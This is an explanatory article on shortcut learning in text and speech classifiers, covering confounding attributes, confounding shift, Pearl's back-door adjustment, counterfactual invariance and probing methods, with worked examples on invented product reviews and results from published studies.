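# Shortcut learning from confounding attributes in text and speech classifiers

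## Confounding attributes and shortcuts: the basic terms

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to learn a rule that gives the right answers on its training data but stops working elsewhere. In text and speech classification, the rule often relies on a background property of the example, such as the kind of product under review, the website that published an article, or the speaker in a recording. A program meant to detect satire may have learned the house style of a few satirical websites and can still score very well on the usual test.

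In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped scattered known failures under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, including real-world use. Researchers already knew the problem by other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face.

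### Training, testing and the random split

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In supervised learning, its developers start with examples that each come with the right answer, called the label. The examples might be a few thousand film reviews, each labeled positive or negative.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, describe the standard way to build a text classifier. One function turns each sentence into a list of numbers $x$, which in the simplest case counts how often each vocabulary word occurs. A second function, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, turns these numbers into a label. Training is a search for the parameter values that minimise the loss, a measure of error on the labelled examples. In logistic regression, $\theta$ holds one weight per word and the output is $1/(1+e^{-\langle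 x,\theta\rangle})$, a number between 0 and 1. Words with large positive weights push the output towards 1, the "positive" label.

When Wang and Culotta fitted such a model to film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received positive weights, but so did "Spielberg", because many of that director's films had good reviews. "Seagal", the surname of a martial-arts actor, received a more negative weight than "failure". The loss does not distinguish words that express an opinion from words that merely appear near opinions of one kind.

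A model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples back as a test set and score the classifier on those. They usually choose the test set by a random split, shuffling all the examples, training on perhaps 80% and testing on the rest. This is a good way to detect memorisation, but it cannot detect a shortcut, because any link between the label and a background property in the full collection will appear at about the same strength in both the training and test sets.

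Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing on pictures that broke the pattern, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules would have passed the original test: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). No number of additional pictures with the same layout could have distinguished between these rules.

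### A rule that uses only the category

In an invented collection of 1,000 product reviews, half are of books and half are of kitchenware. The label is the reviewer's verdict, which is positive for 90% of the book reviews and 10% of the kitchenware reviews. A confounding attribute is a background property that a program can infer from the text and that correlates with the label in the training data, although the label is not meant to record it. Product category is a confounding attribute here, and a program can infer it because a review that mentions chapters, for example, is probably about a book. The rule "books are positive, kitchenware is negative" is a shortcut, which is a decision rule that relies on a confounding attribute and works only while that attribute correlates with the label.

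| Where the rule is applied | Positive book reviews | Positive kitchenware reviews | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original collection | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 450 + 450 | 90% |
| Category and rating unrelated | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 250 + 250 | 50% |
| The link reversed | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 50 + 50 | 10% |

If $p$ is the share of book reviews that are positive and $q$ is the share of kitchenware reviews that are positive, the rule's accuracy on an even mix of the two is $(p + 1 - q)/2$. This equals one half whenever $p = q$, even if 80% of the reviews in both categories are positive. A random split would not expose this weakness, because a test set of 200 reviews from the original collection would contain about 100 from each category, with the original proportions of positive and negative reviews, and the rule would get roughly 180 right.

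The category rule would also beat a rule that uses more relevant evidence. Suppose a second rule judges the opinion words and is right 85% of the time, in either category and for either verdict. It would score five points lower than the category rule on the random split, though it would keep its 85% in all three settings. Combining the two rules doesn't improve accuracy on this collection. When they disagree about a book review, the category rule is more likely to be right (0.9 × 0.15 against 0.1 × 0.85), so the most accurate combination always follows the category. If the opinion words were right 95% of the time, the best combination would follow them instead. This fits a general observation in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, that models tend to learn a shortcut when the features they should use are noisier than the ones they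 should ignore.

Real classifiers behave much like this when someone deliberately plants a link. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took short texts with four emotion labels, from neutral to excitement, and added an opening sentence to each about where the author had written it. A country appeared in none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. The remaining texts named a city. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on these texts. It reached 91.5% accuracy on test texts with the same pattern and 33.7% on texts with the pattern reversed. None of the countries and cities in the test had appeared in training, so the model had learned to distinguish countries from cities rather than memorize a list of names. The planted links were stronger than one would usually expect to occur by accident,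 so the results are best taken as proof that the mechanism exists. How far accuracy falls under a given change in the link (a confounding shift) and whether one can adjust for it are separate questions.

The category rule is still 90% accurate for a shop that will only ever receive reviews like the original 1,000. Wang and Culotta point out that such correlations often don't reduce accuracy, because training and test data share them. It is a mistake, however, to read the 90% as a measure of how well the program recognises opinions.

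### F1 and unweighted average recall

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure of a classifier when one class is rare. McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, collected 320,219 regular and 9,643 satirical German news articles. A classifier that always answered "regular" would be right on 97% of them but would never detect satire.

Two other scores, F1 and unweighted average recall (UAR), deal with this. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) defines both. Precision for a class is the share of the classifier's answers of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low unless both are fairly high. For satire, the program that always answers "regular" has an F1 of 0. UAR, also called macro recall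 and common in emotion recognition, is the mean of the recalls of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The same program would have a recall of 100% on regular news and 0% on satire, hence a UAR of 50%. Opitz shows that guessing without regard to the input gives a UAR of one divided by the number of classes, however uneven the classes are. This makes it easy to compare a UAR with chance, which is 50% for two classes and 12.5% for eight.

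Both scores correct for an uneven spread of labels, but not for an uneven spread of attributes. In the original review collection, the category rule has 90% precision and 90% recall for each class, so its F1 and UAR are also 90%. A better metric can't correct for this when the test set contains the same link between attribute and label as the training set.

### Testing on groups absent from training

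A different split can help. In a held-out-group test, developers keep whole sources, topics or speakers out of training and test only on those. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make a reasonable guess. Developers could discover this only by testing on scans from other hospitals.

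Which groups to hold out depends on what will be new when the system is used. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial built mainly on medical data, treat this as the first decision to make. A system that will be used on new patients needs to be tested on new patients, not just on new recordings of patients in the training data. They also warn that a stable score isn't necessarily a valid one. Someone who repeats a random split a hundred times may get nearly the same score each time because the same people appear in both the training and test sets. The repetition gives a more precise estimate of performance on people already in the training data, not on new people.

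### What "confounder" means

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and Mower Provost (2019), in *Controlling for Confounders in Multimodal Emotion Classification via Adversarial Learning*, start with this strict sense, in which a confounder influences both the input (the voice and the words) and the output (the emotion). In their example, every "sad" recording in a dataset comes from a person under stress, so a classifier may learn to treat stress as sadness. Their review of earlier work uses the word more loosely, to include product categories and publication sources. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, also use both senses. Their abstract describes a confounder as a variable that influences both the text and the label, while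 their introduction describes it only as one that correlates with both.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends reserving the word "confounder" for common causes. That would be tidier, but most work on text and speech classifiers uses it for any attribute correlated with the label, whatever the reason. For example, kitchenware may get more negative reviews than books because it disappoints people more often, or because whoever collected the reviews happened to pick bad saucepans. The survey calls the first kind of correlation world-induced and the second sampling-induced. The difference matters a good deal for guessing whether the correlation will hold in new data, but it doesn't affect how well a rule based on product category scores on the original collection.

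### Crossed, nested and balanced attributes

An attribute is predictive of the label when knowing its value changes the odds of the labels. This depends on how often each attribute value occurs with each label in the data, and the most common arrangements in this field differ considerably.

Product category is a crossed attribute, meaning that each of its values occurs with several labels. Books and kitchenware, for example, both have positive and negative reviews. Category is predictive only because the proportions are uneven, at 90% to 10%. If they were 55% to 45%, the category rule would score only 55%. A crossed attribute also leaves counterexamples in the data. The invented collection has 50 negative book reviews and 50 positive kitchenware reviews. Each of these counts against the category rule during training, and a researcher can use them to build a test set with different proportions.

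When an attribute is nested, each of its values occurs with only one label, so there are no counterexamples. McHardy and colleagues took their regular news from 4 websites and their satire from 11 others, so a lookup table with 15 entries would label the whole corpus correctly. The source is also easy to identify from the text, since a publication's own name is typically among its most frequent words. Changing the proportions of such a corpus cannot separate satire from source, because it contains no satirical articles from regular news sites to give more weight to. The only way to find out which of the two a classifier has learned is to test it on publications that were not in its training data.

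Acted emotional speech is a different case and is easy to misdescribe. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, had 24 actors speak two fixed sentences in eight emotional states. Each actor contributed 60 spoken clips, 8 for each of seven emotions and 4 neutral. The actor is therefore crossed with emotion and also balanced, with identical proportions for all 24, so knowing who is speaking doesn't change the odds of any emotion. The best rule that used only the actor's identity would be right on 8 of 60 clips, about 13%, the same as always answering "angry". The actor is also not a confounder in the strict sense, since the script decided the emotion.

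Yet random splits of this database do give inflated scores. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained and tested the same emotion classifiers twice, first with the same actors in the training and test data and then with the test actors held out. A classifier built on wav2vec2, a speech model with general pre-training on audio, fell from 84.7% to 70.8% in accuracy and from 85.5% to 69.8% in UAR. A classifier can exploit the combination of speaker and emotion, such as the way a particular actor sounds when angry. RAVDESS makes this easy because every actor recorded each sentence twice at the same emotion and intensity, and under an 80/20 random split the other recording of a test clip is in the training set about four times in five. Baah-Mensah and Owusu describe the shortcut as recognising the speaker rather than the emotion, but that can't be quite right for a balanced database,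 as the 13% shows. Some of the drop may also occur because an unfamiliar voice is probably harder to judge, even for a classifier that has learned only emotion.

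## Why accuracy falls when the link between attribute and label changes

A classifier can lose accuracy without meeting a single new speaker, source or product. In the shop with the book and kitchenware reviews, book buyers might become harder to please and kitchenware buyers easier, while half of all reviews are still positive and half are still about books. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, call this a confounding shift. With $Y$ for the label and $Z$ for the confounding attribute, it occurs when

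$$P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid Z) \neq P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid Z),$$

that is, when the share of each label among examples with a given attribute value differs between training and use.

Landeiro and Culotta give the example of a classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. In its training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men are smokers, so words that women use more often get large positive weights. If only 10% of the women in the next batch smoke, those weights produce wrong answers. Landeiro and Culotta give two reasons to expect such changes. A small training set may by chance contain a link that the wider population lacks. Real links also change over time, as when a political topic passes from one party to the other.

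### A sentiment cue against the category

Suppose each review in the invented collection also contains a sentiment cue, an approving or disapproving word that matches the verdict 80% of the time. Suppose too that, for a given verdict, the cue is independent of the category, so positive book reviews contain approving words as often as positive kitchenware reviews do. The odds of a positive verdict based on category alone are 9 to 1 for a book and 1 to 9 for kitchenware, and an approving word then multiplies those odds by 4.

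| Category | Cue | Odds of a positive verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Approving | 9 × 4 = 36 | 0.973 |
| Book | Disapproving | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 0.692 |
| Kitchenware | Approving | 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 | 0.308 |
| Kitchenware | Disapproving | 1 ÷ 36 = 0.03 | 0.027 |

The probability of a positive label exceeds one half for every book review and for no kitchenware review, so the most accurate classifier for this collection is still the category rule. If the link between category and label reverses completely, the rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, while the accuracy of the cue alone stays at 80%. The cue becomes more accurate than the rule before the reversal is complete, once the share of positive reviews is below 80% for books and above 20% for kitchenware.

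Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a software library for simulating such shifts, give a decomposition that makes the failure easy to locate. Let $w$ be the words that depend on the category but not on the verdict, such as "chapters". A prediction from these words alone is

$$P(Y \mid w) = \sum_z P(Y \mid z)\,P(z \mid w).$$

The factor $P(z \mid w)$ represents the classifier's ability to recognise the category. It still holds after the shift, because a review that mentions chapters is still probably about a book. The factor $P(Y \mid z)$ is out of date, so the classifier recognises the category as well as before but predicts the wrong label from it. Accuracy can therefore fall to 10%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

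The shift changes how often the four combinations of category and verdict occur, but not the reviews within each combination. A classifier's overall accuracy is therefore the average of its accuracies on the four combinations, weighted by how often each occurs. Developers who know the category of each test review can estimate the drop in advance by measuring accuracy on each combination in an ordinary test set. This estimate assumes that people keep writing each kind of review the same way.

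### How far accuracy fell on real text

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, measured the effect on three tasks, each with a label and an attribute that take two values:

- **Twitter users.** The label was the user's city, New York or Los Angeles, and the attribute was gender, which they inferred from first names. The set had 6,000 users, spread evenly over the four combinations.
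- **Film reviews.** The label was the verdict in 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDb, and the attribute was whether the film was a horror film.
- **Canadian politicians.** The label was the speaker's party, Liberal or Conservative, and the attribute was whether that party was in government.

For the first two tasks, the researchers created the shift themselves. A bias parameter $b = P(y=1 \mid z=1)$ set, for example, the share of men who lived in New York. They varied $b$ from 0.1 to 0.9 separately in the training and test sets, and averaged the accuracy over five samples for each pair of values. They did this only by choosing which examples to include, without changing any text or labels, and kept the overall shares of each label and each attribute value equal in training and test. In the most extreme Twitter pairs, the shares reversed from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, as in the invented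 reviews.

Plain logistic regression on the words fell from 85% to 60% accuracy in one dataset. Landeiro and Culotta don't name the dataset when they give these figures, but the figures fit the Twitter results and can't come from the film reviews. Accuracy stayed well above 10% because tweets contain strong evidence of the city itself, such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers", so the classifier never depended on gender alone.

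The film reviews are a far weaker example. Apart from one method that did badly throughout, all the accuracies in the main comparison lie between about 75% and 81%, so confounding by the horror genre lowered the plain classifier's accuracy by a few points at most. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the small number of horror films, which make up roughly 18% of the films and 5% of the positive reviews. The study is good evidence that confounding shift can greatly reduce a text classifier's accuracy, but it is not good evidence that film genre has this effect on a sentiment classifier.

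The shift in the Canadian data came from a real election. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th. Governing status was therefore a nested attribute in the older speeches, since every Liberal belonged to the government and every Conservative to the opposition. A classifier trained only on the 36th Parliament cannot separate the language of Liberals from the language of people in power. Landeiro and Culotta trained on the older speeches, added members of the 39th Parliament a few at a time, and found that plain logistic regression was among the slowest methods to recover.

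### Back-door adjustment

Their remedy is a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal inference:

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z).$$

In Pearl's work, $do(x)$ means that someone has intervened to set $x$. Landeiro and Culotta use the formula only for prediction. They make no causal claim, since using a word doesn't cause anyone to live in New York. An ordinary prediction can be written as the same sum with $p(z \mid x)$ in place of $p(z)$. The adjustment therefore uses the attribute's overall frequency in place of whatever the text indicates about it.

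The procedure needs the attribute during training but not in use:

1. Train a classifier on the text together with the attribute, to estimate $p(y \mid x, z)$.
2. Count how common each attribute value is in the training data, to estimate $p(z)$.
3. For a new text, compute the probability of the label once for each possible attribute value.
4. Average these probabilities, weighted by $p(z)$.

For a kitchenware review with an approving word, the ordinary probability of a positive label is 0.308, so the ordinary classifier predicts "negative". The adjusted probability is (0.973 + 0.308)/2 = 0.64, so the adjusted classifier predicts "positive". With a disapproving word, the adjusted probability is (0.692 + 0.027)/2 = 0.36, and the prediction is "negative". The adjusted classifier's predictions therefore match the approving or disapproving word in both categories, and its accuracy stays at 80%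 even if the link between category and label reverses. Its probabilities are less reliable than its predicted labels, because it gives reviews with an approving word a 64% probability of being positive when 80% of them are.

In practice, step 1 consists of adding two features, such as one for men and one for women, to the thousands of word features in a logistic regression. These two features can affect the weights of the others because training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Once the gender features account for the part of the label that gender predicts, the model gains little from also giving weight to words like "makeup" or "bestie", and the penalty pushes those weights towards zero. Engineers usually regard this effect as a fault. For example, an early self-driving system relied so heavily on a ditch beside the training road that it learned little else,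 and it drove poorly where there was no ditch. Landeiro and Culotta produce the effect on purpose, using the attribute features to reduce the weight on words associated with the attribute, and then average the attribute out.

They can also strengthen the effect by giving the added features the value 10 instead of 1. A weight one tenth as large then has the same effect on the prediction and incurs a hundredth of the penalty. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training set were men, the stronger version brought the weights of gendered words close to zero and reduced those of place words only a little. It also corrected the sign of the weights for words that were associated with New York in the whole sample but with Los Angeles among men and among women separately.

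Landeiro and Culotta compared the adjustment with plain logistic regression and three alternatives. Subsampling discards examples until all four combinations of attribute and label are equally common. The matching method pairs each example with one that has the same attribute value and the opposite label, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart. The "sum out" method predicts label and attribute jointly, then adds up each label's probabilities across the attribute values.

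On the Twitter data, the stronger adjustment and subsampling did best under large shifts, scoring about 20 points above plain logistic regression and matching, and up to 30 above the sum-out method. In one setting, the adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When there was no shift, the adjustment lowered accuracy by about 2 points. On the film reviews, the adjustment was again the most robust, but subsampling scored about ten points below every other method because the set had so few positive horror reviews that balancing it meant discarding most of the data.

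Subsampling compared best with the other methods on the Canadian Parliament data. With only five members of the new parliament in the training data, it led the other methods by 5 to 15 points, and the stronger adjustment needed 58 members to overtake it. This is expected with a nested attribute, because discarding most of the old speeches works best until the data contain some Liberals in opposition.

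### Noisy attributes, gradual shifts and several attributes at once

The method requires the attribute of every training example, which is often unrealistic to collect for properties like gender or age. In their 2017 study, Landeiro and Culotta used a second classifier to predict the attribute. Its errors make the link between attribute and label look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation bias, so the adjustment corrects too little.

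They tried two repairs. The simpler one drops examples whose guessed gender is uncertain, but a strict threshold of 90% confidence removed about half the training data. The other, correlation matching, first estimates the true correlation $r$ from the observed one $r'$:

$$r = r'\sqrt{1 + V_e/V_z},$$

where $V_z$ is the variance of the attribute and $V_e$ the variance of the errors in guessing it. It then flips guesses until the data have roughly that correlation.

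In the Twitter location task, correlation matching raised F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts. This was close to the result with the recorded genders, although the gender classifier had an F1 of only 0.784. Dropping uncertain examples raised F1 by a few points at most. When the gender classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, correlation matching lowered performance overall. A second task, telling smokers from non-smokers among 4,084 Twitter users, was harder, with a best F1 of around 0.75. In that task, the adjustment lowered F1 by about 5 points when there was no shift, even with the recorded genders.

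In their 2018 article, Landeiro and Culotta also tested a natural, gradual shift. They predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with topic (healthcare or other) as the confounding attribute. They trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on periods from January 2014 to August 2016, using different members for training and testing. The correlation between party and topic changed by up to 0.4, a quarter of the largest shift in the Twitter location experiment. Even so, the F1 of logistic regression fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at the largest shift. The adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher there, avoiding roughly half the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be unrelated to healthcare, because political vocabulary changes in other ways over three years.

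They also tried adjusting for two attributes at once, on reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate local businesses. Adjusting for the kind of business (food or other) and its location (Scotland or Wisconsin) improved F1 by up to 15% relative to the plain classifier and never lowered it by more than 2%. When they replaced location with the reviewer's gender, adjusting for gender slightly reduced accuracy. A linear model helps explain why. Suppose that the label is $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z$, where $x$ is a text feature and $z$ is the attribute, and that $z = \delta_0 + \delta_1 x$. A model that leaves out $z$ gives $x$ the weight $\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta_1$. The distortion $\beta_2\delta_1$ is large only if the attribute is related to both the label and the text. Gender was only weakly related to the text of the Yelp reviews, and a classifier trained to detect it reached an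 F1 of only 0.64. There was therefore little distortion to correct, and the extra features mostly encouraged overfitting.

All of these results are for logistic regression on words. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) later applied the adjustment to clinical notes, with the hospital of origin as the attribute. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) applied it to text features from the language model Llama. Both papers still used logistic regression as the final classifier.

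Back-door adjustment doesn't seem to work well for networks that adjust all their weights during training. Tan and colleagues tried it with BERT on five datasets in which they had reversed the link between attribute and label, and measured accuracy on whichever group the classifier handled worse. It did worse than ordinary training on three of the five. It scored 0.38 on one set of online comments, where ordinary training scored 0.51, and 0.52 on notes about drug use, where ordinary training scored 0.83. They tested it only with default settings, and they note that it wasn't designed for such networks. One likely reason it failed is that BERT can reshape its features during training, so a penalty on the final weights no longer keeps category words out of the prediction.

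### When relying on the attribute is the right choice

If 90% of book reviews are positive, the category is legitimate evidence about a review's label as long as that mix stays stable. Ignoring the category lowers accuracy by 10 points in the invented collection. The losses in the real data are smaller, about 2 points for the Twitter users and 5 for the smokers.

If the link reverses completely with probability $\pi$, the category rule has an expected accuracy of $0.9 - 0.8\pi$, which is higher than the cue's 80% only if $\pi$ is below one in eight. A shop with steady customers might reasonably accept that risk, but a researcher who trains on one year's tweets to study the next year's politics probably shouldn't.

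A stable mix is also not enough if some errors matter more than others. The category rule misclassifies every negative book review, including those in the original collection. A publisher who used it to find complaints about books would find none, even though the rule is 90% accurate.

A third option, besides trusting the old link or ignoring the attribute, is to measure the new link. After a complete reversal, swapping the classifier's answers would bring its score back to 90%. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) describes a method that re-estimates the mix of labels and attributes at the time of use, and reports that, when the mix has shifted, the method outperforms both ordinary classifiers and classifiers that ignore the attribute. This can work without any new labels. Suppose that 26% of the new book reviews contain an approving word. If a share $p$ of the reviews are positive, the expected figure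 is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, so $p$ must be 10%. This calculation assumes that, among reviews with the same verdict, approving words are equally common in every category. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves more generally that, under the same kind of condition, reliable features are sufficient to learn how to use the unreliable ones in a new setting, given enough unlabelled data from it. This approach requires collecting a batch of new texts first, and the reliable features have to stay reliable.

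Some data also support the objection. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, discuss a comparison by Nastl and Hardt on 16 tabular datasets. Models that used every available variable did better than models restricted to plausible causes of the outcome, in both familiar and new settings. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to unrecorded common causes. A variable that has no effect on the outcome may still carry information about such a cause. They prove that when these hidden causes exist, features with a constant relation to the outcome are not sufficient for the best prediction. It is unclear how much of this applies to text, where thousands of words may reveal the same attribute.

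### Invariance as a formal requirement

The demand that "category shouldn't matter" is vague until someone specifies what must stay the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, do so by imagining a change to the attribute. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if the attribute had been $z$ and everything else had been as it was. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to the attribute if

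$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

An invariant classifier would give the same answer for a review of a saucepan as for the review the same person would have written of a novel they felt the same way about. Only one of the two reviews exists, so researchers can't check for invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet in observed data. The right condition depends on the causal relationships in that data.

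In sentiment classification, the label influences the text, because reviewers write according to their opinion. An invariant classifier's predictions must then be independent of the attribute within each label, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. The cue meets this condition because it is approving in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, whatever the product. In other tasks the text influences the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful. If a common cause links the votes to the attribute, the predictions must be independent of the attribute without conditioning on the label, $f(X) \perp Z$.

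Applying the wrong condition can greatly reduce accuracy. Plain independence would require the classifier to label book and kitchenware reviews positive equally often. In the original collection, 90% of book reviews and 10% of kitchenware reviews are positive, so accuracy under this condition cannot exceed 60%, even if the classifier could detect the sentiment of every review perfectly.

To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, adding a penalty for violating one condition or the other. Sentiment was the attribute. One label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which influences the text, and the other was how helpful readers found the review, which the text influences. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the link between sentiment and label changed, and for helpfulness it fell below chance. The penalty that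 matched the causal direction reduced the fall, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat when the link stayed the same. The mismatched penalty made the "Clothing" classifier more sensitive to swapped sentiment words. These experiments show that the choice of condition matters in practice, but they don't measure how far sentiment classifiers rely on product category.

Invariance adds a guarantee to the earlier experimental results. If predictions are independent of the attribute within each label, the classifier is equally accurate on positive book reviews and positive kitchenware reviews, and likewise on negative ones. Changing the proportions of book and kitchenware reviews within each label then does not change overall accuracy. Tan and colleagues prove this for any change in $P(Y \mid Z)$ that keeps the overall share of each label the same.

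The guarantee covers stability, but a stable classifier may not be the best one. Veitch and colleagues show that the most accurate invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance if two further conditions hold. First, every attribute value must occur with more than one label, which is true of crossed attributes but not nested ones. Second, the link between attribute and label must be "purely spurious", meaning roughly that the words the attribute influences carry no further information about the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that purely spurious links are the less common case in language. For instance, "scary" is praise in a review of a horror film but often a complaint in a review of a children's film, so a classifier that must ignore genre also loses some information about the reviewer's opinion.

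Invariance is also hard to achieve. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, the link between source and label was about 80% to 20% in the training data and reversed in the test data. On the group it handled worse, BERT with ordinary training scored an average of 0.57 over three datasets with different text sources. Methods that try to make a network's features independent of the source scored between 0.56 and 0.59. Discarding examples until source and label were unrelated, much as Landeiro and Culotta had done in 2016, gave 0.65, and duplicating the rarer examples gave 0.64. Both remedies need some examples of every combination of source and label, and Tan and colleagues tested only attributes with two values. With hundreds of sources, some with only a handful of texts, balancing the data would leave very little to train on.

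## Information a model contains, information it uses, and how training can remove it

In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, trying to make a network's features independent of a text's source barely improved accuracy after a shift. Features are the numbers a network computes from an input before its last layer turns them into a label. The source may still have been present in the features, or removing it may also have removed useful evidence. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to keep three claims separate.

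| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A second classifier can read the attribute from the model's features | The second classifier's accuracy on new examples, compared with what guessing would achieve |
| The model's predictions change when only the attribute changes | Predictions before and after someone alters the attribute, either in the input or in the features |
| Accuracy falls when the attribute's link to the label changes | A test set with different proportions, or separate accuracies for examples that fit the link and examples that break it |

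An attribute that can be read from a model's features may have no effect on its predictions. Suppose a classifier for the invented reviews has only one feature, the sentiment cue that is right 80% of the time. The classifier does not use the category, yet someone who knows only that feature can guess the category correctly 74% of the time, because 370 of the 500 reviews with an approving word are about books. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medical data in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*. Features that record only a disease will still give some information about a patient's group if the disease is more common in one group.

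An attribute can also affect predictions without making them fragile. A classifier that treats "scary" differently in reviews of horror films and children's films uses the genre, but it will stay accurate as long as reviewers keep using the word that way. A fall in accuracy on new data doesn't by itself show that a particular attribute is responsible, because vocabulary and many other things may also have changed.

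### Probes and their baselines

Researchers usually use a probe to read an attribute from a model's features. They freeze the trained model, run examples through it, record the features $h$ at one layer, and train a second classifier, the probe, to predict the attribute from $h$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting neural networks, writes a linear probe as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

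A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common answer is right. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the features that BERT uses to predict words. A probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right for 93.5% of words, and a probe for the beginnings of phrases was right for 85.1%. The second result is stronger, because always giving the most common answer is right 86.1% of the time for named entities but only 59.3% of the time for phrase beginnings. Probes for publication source in the satire corpus of McHardy and colleagues need the same comparison, because one newspaper supplied more than half of the articles.

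A stricter baseline is a similar model trained on data where the attribute cannot help with the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built such a baseline for verb tense, using models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help distinguish the labels, and others on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. Probes recovered tense about equally well from both, with 82.8% and 82.9% accuracy for one type of network, compared with 50% for guessing.

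Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, still above chance. In an artificial task with strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter that Ravichander and colleagues had inserted at random, so networks evidently retain much information that their task doesn't require.

Ravichander and colleagues did not check whether changing the tense would change the predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues came closer by removing a property from BERT's features and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

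Removing information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the control lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2% compared with 94.0% before, even though the probe had predicted this property well. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its original training, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for the control. So a probe can detect phrase beginnings at this point in the network, but they have almost no effect on what the network computes afterwards. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used them.

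A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, yet changing those parts reversed predictions. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

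### Word weights and attention weights

In logistic regression on words, it is easy to tell whether the model uses a word, because the word's weight is the amount by which one occurrence changes the score. One occurrence of a word with a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 2.7. The large weights that Wang and Culotta found for "Spielberg" and "Seagal" are therefore direct evidence that these names affect the prediction.

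You can't tell from the classifier's weights whether the names should affect its predictions. To judge this, Wang and Culotta looked for sentences with similar wording but a different word in the same place. They matched a sentence praising a film "under the direction of spielberg" with one about a film "under the direction of kevin", and both were positive. But "refreshing to see" matched "rare to see" in a negative sentence. They used such comparisons and 200 to 300 hand-labelled words to train a second classifier to tell spurious words from genuine ones, with moderate to high success. Removing the words it ranked as most likely spurious could improve accuracy on sentences where a name is misleading, such as a negative sentence that mentions Spielberg.

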